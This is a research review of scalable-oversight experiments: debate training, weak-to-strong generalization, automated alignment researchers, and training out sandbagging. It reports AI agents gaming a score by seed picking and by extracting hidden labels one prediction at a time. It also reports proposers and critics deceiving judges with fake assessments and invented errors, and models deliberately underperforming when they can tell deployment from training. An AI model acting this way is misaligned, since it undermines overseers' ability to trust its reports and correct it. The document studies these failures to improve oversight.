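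In 2026, another team used actual reinforcement learning on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. The team compared consultancy and RLVR with two forms of debate, a shorter one in which the critic spoke once and a longer one in which the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

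The proposer became more accurate under every method. With the weak judge, its final accuracy under both forms of debate was between its accuracy under consultancy and under RLVR, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, all the methods gave similar results.

The judge's verdicts got worse during the same training. In the longer debate with the weak judge, agreement with the true answers dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully and to save its attack for the last speech, which the proposer could not answer. The same approach misled the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

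The proposer could still improve because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, she rejects most right solutions, but they receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. This works only while the judge can tell them apart to some degree. If a critic persuaded her to reject everything, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

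These results come from one training run per method, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the methods, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and was visible in the transcripts.

### A frozen judge and AIME-like problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the largest of these experiments. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They used half the problems for training and half for validation. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, slightly more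 than the larger model could before training.

In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the judge reads a solution and decides whether its final answer is correct. In debate, a critic first argues against the proposer's solution. The proposer's reward r is the share of the judge's eight votes that it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r. The same model plays both roles, each in about half of every training batch. Both roles can reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. Only the RLVR comparison uses the correct answers in training.

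To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times R \times C \times W}}$$

TP, FP and FN are the same counts as in the F1 score for correct programs, and TN counts the wrong solutions the judge rejects. A and R are the total numbers of solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and C and W are the numbers that are really correct and wrong. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Here is a hypothetical example with 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions:

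| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 68 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The proposer's reward rises in one kind of hacking and falls in the other, but the MCC falls in both.

### Peak accuracy and the 45% figure

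Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak accuracies on the validation problems were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

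$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

Comparing peak accuracy favors the baseline. Kenton and colleagues found each run's peak by checking its answers, which a developer could not do on a task without known answers. The developer would see the reward rise, keep training and lose accuracy without knowing it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points.

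The statistical evidence is limited. The baseline figure pools three runs differing only in random seed. The debate figure pools four runs, three with different word limits for the critic and one with a different prompt. RLVR had a single run, so the size of the gap in the PGR depends on one measurement. If RLVR's true peak were 75.85%, the lower bound Kenton and colleagues give, the PGR would be about 66%.

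They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats all the sampled solutions as independent, when many answer the same question. Ten attempts at one easy problem will probably all succeed, and they provide much less evidence than attempts at ten different problems.

The stability result may also be confounded. Kenton and colleagues quartered the learning rate for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to write solutions. Each step therefore put less pressure on the proposer to exploit the judge. A baseline with the same learning rate would help show how much this matters. The weaker pressure probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the proposer also behaved differently late in training.

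### What the models learned to exploit

In the baseline, the proposer learned to include text made to look like someone else's assessment of its solution. Nearly a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped difficult steps and sometimes claimed that the problem was faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

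One wrong answer that the judge accepted was to a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order, letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer noted that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. The judge repeated this reasoning. The answer would be right if letter 9 always came first after lunch, but letter 9 may already be finished, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the combinations gives the correct answer, 704.

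A critic can help in such cases by pointing to the one assumption that fails. In another problem, a proposer had to find the minimum value of an expression and treated a necessary condition on a cubic equation as if it were sufficient. In well under 100 words, the critic explained that the equation did not have three positive roots at the supposed minimum, so that value could not occur, and the judge rejected the solution.

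The critic's behaviour also changed. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did. Instead, it pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt, because they were rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

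Kenton and colleagues accept a misleading critic in principle, since nobody would deploy it. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client regardless of guilt. A proposer trained against such a critic should learn to write very convincing solutions. But the comparison holds only if the judge can reject bad arguments, and they admit that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence.

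Exploits may also generalise to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only 20% of the problems, the model improved more readily at persuading the judge on new problems than at solving them. The judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas most mathematical skills apply to only some. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could change a model's behaviour on many others.

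Judge hacking does not occur in every set-up, though. Selection against the judge improved accuracy on the Arcadia puzzles. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) re-examines a study that Kenton and colleagues cite as evidence that RLHF can reward convincing falsehoods. It covers only one setting, QuALITY questions with a general reward model, where the hacking disappeared after minor fixes and a switch to a newer language model. After further bug fixes, training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. Whether a model learns to deceive its judge thus depends partly on experimental details that have little to do with the gap between model and judge.

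### Limits on the critic's words

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe longer text, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the rules restrict the players.

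To solve this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critiques that exceeded the limit. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

Even with a word limit, the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The limit reduces this advantage but can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. On a competition problem, 100 words are often enough. A mistaken assumption that affects a whole research plan could take much longer to explain, so the critic would have to leave out evidence that the judge needs. Developers would have to raise the limit as tasks got longer, and the experiments suggest that a judge of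 this strength might not judge reliably if critics could write more. Recursive debate could ease this trade-off, since each speech has to address only one sub-claim, but neither training experiment used it.

### Why rebuttals can matter during training

Elasky and colleagues found that judges did just as well without rebuttals at inference time. In their companion post, they warn against concluding that rebuttals have no value in training.

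Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate in which the proposer could rebut the critique. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst in the baseline, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made the proposer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

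The critic in Elasky and colleagues' debates could agree with the proposer and seldom attacked a correct solution, so the proposer had few false criticisms to answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and during training it almost stopped conceding. Without a rebuttal from the proposer, the critic facing the weakened judge relied mostly on bluffs, including invented errors and misquotations, and easily swayed the judge. Allowing rebuttals made the judge focus more on the mathematics again, even though the rebuttals were often loud and accusatory.

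The order of speeches probably also matters. In the longer debates on MATH, the critic spoke last and used that position to mislead the judge, while in the debates with the weakened judge, the proposer spoke last. An extra turn may help only if it goes to a side that otherwise could not answer a lie.

This is the closest these experiments come to widening the gap between judge and debaters, and the result is encouraging. However, even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC declined about as fast as the standard judge's did without one, and from a lower starting point. The judge was also weakened artificially, by not being allowed to think, so it differs from a careful person facing a system whose reasoning she cannot follow.

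### Models with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also gave some proposers a prompt telling them to produce a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first these proposers followed the prompt, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in their solutions. As training continued, they stopped following it and solved the problems correctly, with peak accuracy similar to proposers given the normal prompt. With the standard judge, verdicts again stayed more reliable under debate than under the baseline.

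In a further test with the weakened judge, both players were instructed to mislead. Training still removed the instruction's effect on the proposer, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But the critic kept inventing errors, because the judge kept believing them.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test. Training can easily override a prompt, but it might not so easily override a goal that a model acquired through earlier training. A capable model with such a goal could also behave well during training because it expected to benefit later. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, but two misaligned players could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that training starts with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

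### Knowing an error and conveying it

The critic stopped improving fairly early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer's solutions and trained critics with the true answers. One critic earned reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. Another earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments, but it improved only slowly.

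The critic could therefore recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial judgement. This matters for scaling because a more capable critic would know more without necessarily becoming better at explaining it. The task may also have made explanation harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Even after accepting that a step was wrong, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

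Several simpler ways of protecting the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, since the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps produced a lower peak and a steeper decline, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than the baseline. Neither did debates in which the critic stayed fixed while the proposer trained, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that both players have to learn together. The Arcadia experiments suggested the opposite, since an ordinary prompted critic was enough. The results may differ because a proposer choosing among 50 drafts has little chance to learn which errors a fixed critic misses, whereas a proposer in a long training run has thousands of attempts. Different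 tasks and models could also explain it.

### Why the two training experiments disagree

The experiment on MATH found that debate made judge hacking worse as training went on, while Kenton and colleagues found that it made judge hacking less severe. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

| | MATH experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that debates | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
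| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Difficulty at the start | Model already solves most problems | Model still fails on many |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No length limit |
| Length of critique | At most 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge's verdicts | Increasingly reject correct solutions | Stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model had largely saturated MATH before training began, and they think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. On a saturated task, a critic has few real errors to find. If nine out of ten solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most one debate in ten against an accurate judge, and it can win more only by making false accusations. The limit on private reasoning makes this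 worse, because finding a subtle error takes much more thought than making an accusation.

Critique length is probably the more important difference. A critic on MATH could write several hundred words. When Kenton and colleagues let their own critic write at length, it dominated the debate in much the same way, even though their problems were harder and the critic's reasoning was unrestricted. Both experiments therefore point to the same failure when critiques are not tightly limited.

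The results still differ for the proposer, which kept improving on MATH but collapsed in the preliminary Gemini runs. The run on MATH may have ended before the judge lost all ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, or the two training algorithms may respond differently to a judge that rejects almost everything. Neither team varied difficulty, reasoning length and critique length separately, so their results cannot show how tight the limit would have to be for a stronger critic or a weaker judge.

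## Weak-to-strong training, from language tasks to chess, mathematics and code

In a debate, a critic tries to keep the judge from making mistakes, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the mistakes in the weaker model's labels and relies on the stronger model, the student, not to learn them. Its success depends heavily on the task, and the most encouraging early results came from language benchmarks.

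### Language, chess and chatbot replies

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both supervisors and students. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. They turned 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best next move, and reward modelling, where it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. RLHF gets its rewards from reward models, so this task is the closest to how a developer might use weak-to-strong training.

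| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Falls | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the conversations |

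Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, which Burns and colleagues stress was not a foregone conclusion. As students got stronger, a given supervisor's labels generally worked better on the language benchmarks but worse on chess. With the smallest chess supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, while the ceiling, set by students trained on true labels, kept rising.

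### Why the tasks gave different results

Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language and reward modelling as an open question. Their other experiments suggest that part of the answer is how easily a model's knowledge can be drawn out. When they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt for seven of the language tasks, without fine-tuning, the largest models often did about as well as fine-tuned ones. Such a model needs little training beyond an indication of which task to do, and even poor labels can provide that.

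They tested this idea on reward modelling by first training the student to continue the conversations in the dataset, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The result fits the explanation, but some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so training on them may also have helped the student in other ways.

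Chess fits this pattern less well. The pretraining data included many chess games, and larger models solved more puzzles without any fine-tuning. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, fine-tuning on its labels sometimes suppressed this ability, and the student chose worse moves than it had before fine-tuning.

The form of the labels may be to blame. On a balanced yes-or-no question, any useful supervisor is right more than half the time. A chess label is one move out of perhaps thirty, so a supervisor can do far better than chance and still be wrong on most puzzles. Its student then trains mostly on bad moves. Writing a program or a proof is like chess in this respect, whereas deciding whether a finished program works is a yes-or-no question. A good result on checking code is therefore weak evidence about training a model to write it.

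### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards the supervisor's label even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which amounts to replacing the label with a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

Here w is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes", and ŝ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and, for the largest students, rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 30% chance of being correct and the student's answer is that it is correct. The target is 0.3 at the start of training. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training reinforces the student's answer instead of correcting it.

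With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

In the rounding step, Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half the student's answers in each batch count as "yes", which requires knowing the right proportion in advance. They consider this practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out using it for chess moves or programs.

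A more basic problem is that the method helps when the student's answer is better than the supervisor's label, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. This happens because the supervisor's label makes up only a quarter of the target. On a benchmark, researchers can use the answer key to tell which has happened, but a supervisor far less capable than the student would not have one.

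### Smaller steps

On chess, the PGR was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small and low when it was large. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh puzzles for the next. With two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it had levelled off.

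Bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. This makes sense because a wider gap between supervisor and student had not lowered the PGR in either setting. Bootstrapping can help when the gap is too large for the student to learn well in one step, but it can't do much when the student learns little even from a supervisor close to its own level, as happened with reward modelling.

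A chain of this kind also needs models at every level in between. Burns and colleagues' plan for aligning advanced systems explicitly assumes that progress will be gradual enough for developers to work with somewhat superhuman models before vastly superhuman ones arrive. They suggest that the gap to bridge might be at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

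It may seem odd that a model can learn more from labels than the labels contain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a precise condition for tasks where the answer is a number. Let t be the true answers, w the supervisor's labels and s the predictions of a student trained on those labels. If d is the average squared difference between two sets of answers, then

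$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

In an invented example, a student estimates how many hours it will take to review each of two programs, one with 1,000 lines and the other with 3,000. The student can learn only a single rate, in hours per thousand lines.

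| | Short program | Long program | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Supervisor's label | 6 | 8 | (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 |
| Student's prediction | 3 | 9 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 |

The student fits the labels 6 and 8 most closely at three hours per thousand lines. It misses them by 3 and 1, so the misfit is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the student's error is 10 − 5 = 5. The student improves on the supervisor only on average, since on the long program it is off by three hours, one hour more than the supervisor.

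Now suppose the supervisor's labels are 3 and 9. These are also wrong, but the student can reproduce them exactly, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. The guaranteed gain therefore depends on whether the student can reproduce the supervisor's errors.

Charikar and colleagues trace this to differences in how the two models represent the data. They compare the student to someone who speaks Spanish and French and can draw on features of both to learn Italian, which a person with one language cannot do. In the example, the student's only feature was length, which happened to be the right one, and it could not represent the supervisor's habit of overestimating short programs.

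The proof is geometric. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor's labels within the set of functions it can learn. If the true function also lies in that set, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. The set has to be convex, meaning any mixture of two learnable functions is also learnable. This holds when developers train only the last layer of a network. If the true function lies slightly outside the set, or the student has limited training data, error terms weaken the guarantee. The data term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

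*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, including yes-or-no labels. It also replaces the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted combination of several models. This adds another error term, which shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any true answers, which makes the theorem attractive for tasks nobody can grade. But the theorem gives only the student's improvement over the supervisor, so a developer who doesn't know the supervisor's error rate still doesn't know how wrong the student is. The guarantee also assumes that the student can represent the truth, and a large misfit could equally mean that it can't.

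The gains Burns and colleagues reported probably have a somewhat different source. They fine-tuned whole networks, which can express far more than a last layer, and expected that with unlimited data the student would copy its supervisor perfectly and the PGR would fall to zero. But they trained briefly on limited data, so the student didn't have time to learn all of the supervisor's errors.

Training for longer can therefore do harm. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points at large gaps, but a developer without true labels could not do that. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that also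 imply the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels. The bounds further imply that, however capable the student is, the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right.

### Errors that are easy to copy

The theorem predicts that students gain nothing from a supervisor whose errors they can reproduce. Burns and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on science questions, using supervisors built from only some of a language model's internal features. A student with all the features could imitate such a supervisor perfectly, and it ended up hardly more accurate. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than those labels. Random errors follow no pattern, so the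 student learned the pattern in the correct labels.

They then added random errors to the labels of one of the imitable supervisors. The student learned to ignore these errors but still copied the supervisor's systematic ones, so its accuracy recovered only to about the supervisor's original level.

Human errors are unlikely to be random. Reviewers may approve programs that look tidy, or repeatedly miss the same class of bug. Any capable model can recognise tidy code, so it could learn from the reviewers' labels to approve it too. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions in a dataset, and student models learned this simple pattern much faster than they learned the errors of a small language model.

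Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too hopeful. One is that future systems may imitate people more easily than today's models imitate smaller ones. In their experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, which is good news if the trend continues. However, nobody had pretrained these students on text by small language models, whereas all large models train on an enormous amount of text by people.

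To test the case where imitation is easiest, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so a student could match its labels by repeating what it had just read. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because a real system would have to predict its supervisor's opinion instead of reading it. Still, the confidence loss had been the best method on these tasks, and it lost nearly all its benefit even though the tasks and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same.

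### Answers the student has already seen

The other reason is that the pretraining text already contains human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the language benchmarks, almost certainly appear there in some form.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in an experiment with images. The students were DINO models, which learn from images without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. They trained only a simple final layer on AlexNet's labels.

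| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Weak labels can thus elicit categories that nobody taught the student by name. The experiment removes human answers from pretraining, but the task is still no harder than human-level, since people can see what the pictures show and people chose the categories. The stronger student was more accurate but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

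### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization involves a form of distribution shift, because the student must apply what it learned from easy problems to harder ones unlike those in its training.

Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings that reflect how hard people found them. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, with rating cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

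The results on language tasks were more encouraging than those in chess. Training on harder examples generally worked better in both, but large models trained only on easy language examples often did well. Chess is the more informative test, however, because its difficulty ratings come from people, whereas the researchers had to infer the difficulty of each language question from the size of model that could answer it.

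### Debate as a source of labels

If a student copies systematic errors, one remedy is to improve the labels before training. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) proposes doing this through debate. Two auxiliary models take opposite sides on whether a proposed answer to a SciQ question is correct. They exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and the weak model reads their final explanations and assigns a label. The student then trains on these labels as usual.

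The two methods complement each other in principle, since debate could remove some errors and the student could avoid learning some of those that remain. But debate may also change the kind of errors that remain. A small model's unaided mistakes have proved fairly hard for a large model to copy, but mistakes caused by a persuasive debater would depend on what makes an argument persuasive, which a strong student could probably learn to predict. Researchers combining the methods would need to compare the structure of the errors as well as their number. SciQ is also an easy place to start, since the student has probably already learned the science.

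### Automated researchers at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents achieved the largest improvement in PGR reported so far among these experiments. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to decide which of two chat replies was better, a task much like the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had poor results.

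Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best one. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem, each with its own workspace, a loosely worded research direction and access to a forum for sharing results. The agents could submit predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, the agents' best method reached 0.97.

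Several of the agents' methods relied on the student's own knowledge and used the weak labels sparingly. One that scored 0.93 works roughly like this:

1. It searches the student's internal activity for a signal that reverses when the two replies change places, as a real preference should.
2. This signal has no built-in direction, so the method uses the weak labels to decide which end means "better".
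3. It trains the student mainly on examples where the signal and the weak label agree.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving in directions that make its preferences more confident and more consistent when the replies change places.

In the extreme case, the supervisor contributes little more than the direction in step 2. This is fine if the student already has the right concept. It would be worse if the most consistent signal in a more capable system were only close to the right concept, such as what people tend to approve of, because a weak supervisor's labels might fit either one.

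### How much of the 0.97 carries over

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the best methods performed on two tasks that the agents had not used when developing the methods. Both tasks involve judging whether a solution is correct.

| Method | Chat replies | Checking mathematics | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | Below 0.94 | About half of 0.47 |
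| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Lower than 0.97 | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The mathematics result is strong. The researchers let themselves adjust settings for each task but not change the method. On code, the best method lost half its effect but still doubled the human-tuned score. The second method depended on the student's answers before fine-tuning, and Wen and colleagues attribute its failure to those answers being much poorer on code. This pattern is expected, because a method that elicits what a model knows should fail where the model knows little.

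The training and test questions also differed in difficulty or source. On code, the students trained on easy to medium problems, and part of the test used harder ones. On mathematics, part of the test came from AIME problems. Good results on these unfamiliar questions are limited evidence that a method is sound, because some of the agents' shortcuts worked on them too. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. Another worked out which groups of programs came from the same model and which of those models tended to be correct. Others ran the programs against their own tests.

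The agents also gamed the score directly. They picked random seeds that happened to score well, and they worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the PGR changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But because the agents could make unlimited submissions, they were in effect tuning their methods on the chat test set, so the 0.97 is less trustworthy than the 0.94 and 0.47 from the other tasks.

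When the team tried the approach at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, chat preferences improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective, and the more detailed post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. Claude Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too faint to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, since they only looked at a single-token choice between A and B. Because the trial used only one method and one way of measuring preferences, it is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models, but there is no positive result at that scale.

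The search also needed true labels, because the server calculated every PGR by comparing predictions with a hidden answer key. To supervise a system on tasks without a key, a developer would have to find a method on tasks that have one and trust it to work on the others. Early tests of that step, on code and at production scale, went much less well than the search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also needs a trustworthy score, and the researchers chose problems such as deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks already measure them.

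The student also had only eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, though it belonged to a newer generation of models. Burns and colleagues tested much larger gaps in size.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In all these experiments, the student may fail to show what it knows, but not deliberately. In 2026, Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, studied deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. They tested whether weaker supervisors could train a model out of it, according to *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. The model was gpt-oss-120b, and the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to produce answers to olympiad mathematics, hard science questions and programming problems, not just check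 them.

The percentages below are shares of the model's real ability. They don't measure improvement over the supervisor, as the PGR does.

| Training | Share of ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost nothing on mathematics |
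| Imitating weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

Reinforcement learning failed in two ways. When the weak supervisor supplied the reward, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, the same judge hacking that appeared in training without a critic. Basing the reward on ten problems with verified answers prevented this, but the model almost never produced a correct answer, so it earned almost no reward. For example, a model that answers correctly once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts at each of ten problems has about an 8% chance of getting any of the 80 attempts right.

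Imitation avoids this problem because it changes what the model attempts. The supervisor's answers may be poor, but they are honest attempts at the task. A model that imitates them will sometimes answer correctly, and reinforcement learning can then make correct answers more common. According to The Decoder, imitation followed by reinforcement learning also worked on a model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor, because the imitation stage weakened its ability to deceive.

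This is better evidence than the language benchmarks provide that weak supervision can elicit abilities in mathematics and code. On mathematics, the ten verified answers helped more than a large supply of answers from a very weak supervisor. This is perhaps the most practical finding, because experts could often produce ten reliable answers even in a field where they could not grade thousands.

The recovery depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could, the share recovered with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the model answered correctly during training but kept underperforming in deployment, and the reinforcement-learning stage undid part of the gains from imitation. More capable models tend to be better at noticing when they are being tested, so this condition probably becomes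 harder to meet as the gap widens.

Sandbagging induced by researchers may also be shallower than sandbagging a model develops on its own. The tasks were short, and each question had a single answer. In a research project that takes days, a model could deliberately load the wrong data file or introduce a subtle logical error halfway through, and a weak supervisor would have trouble telling this from an honest mistake.

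## Fitted scaling curves for oversight

Most experiments compare a few pairs of models, and their results don't predict what would happen with a pair much further apart in capability. In 2025, Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt to express oversight success as a function of capability. They had 15 language models play four games in which one side oversees the other, fitted lines showing how each side's skill changes with general ability, and extended those lines to wider gaps. They wanted a number because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards, such as the US limit of one in 10,000 per year on a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage.

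### From general ability to skill at one game

Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' scores. Here, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{overseen}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

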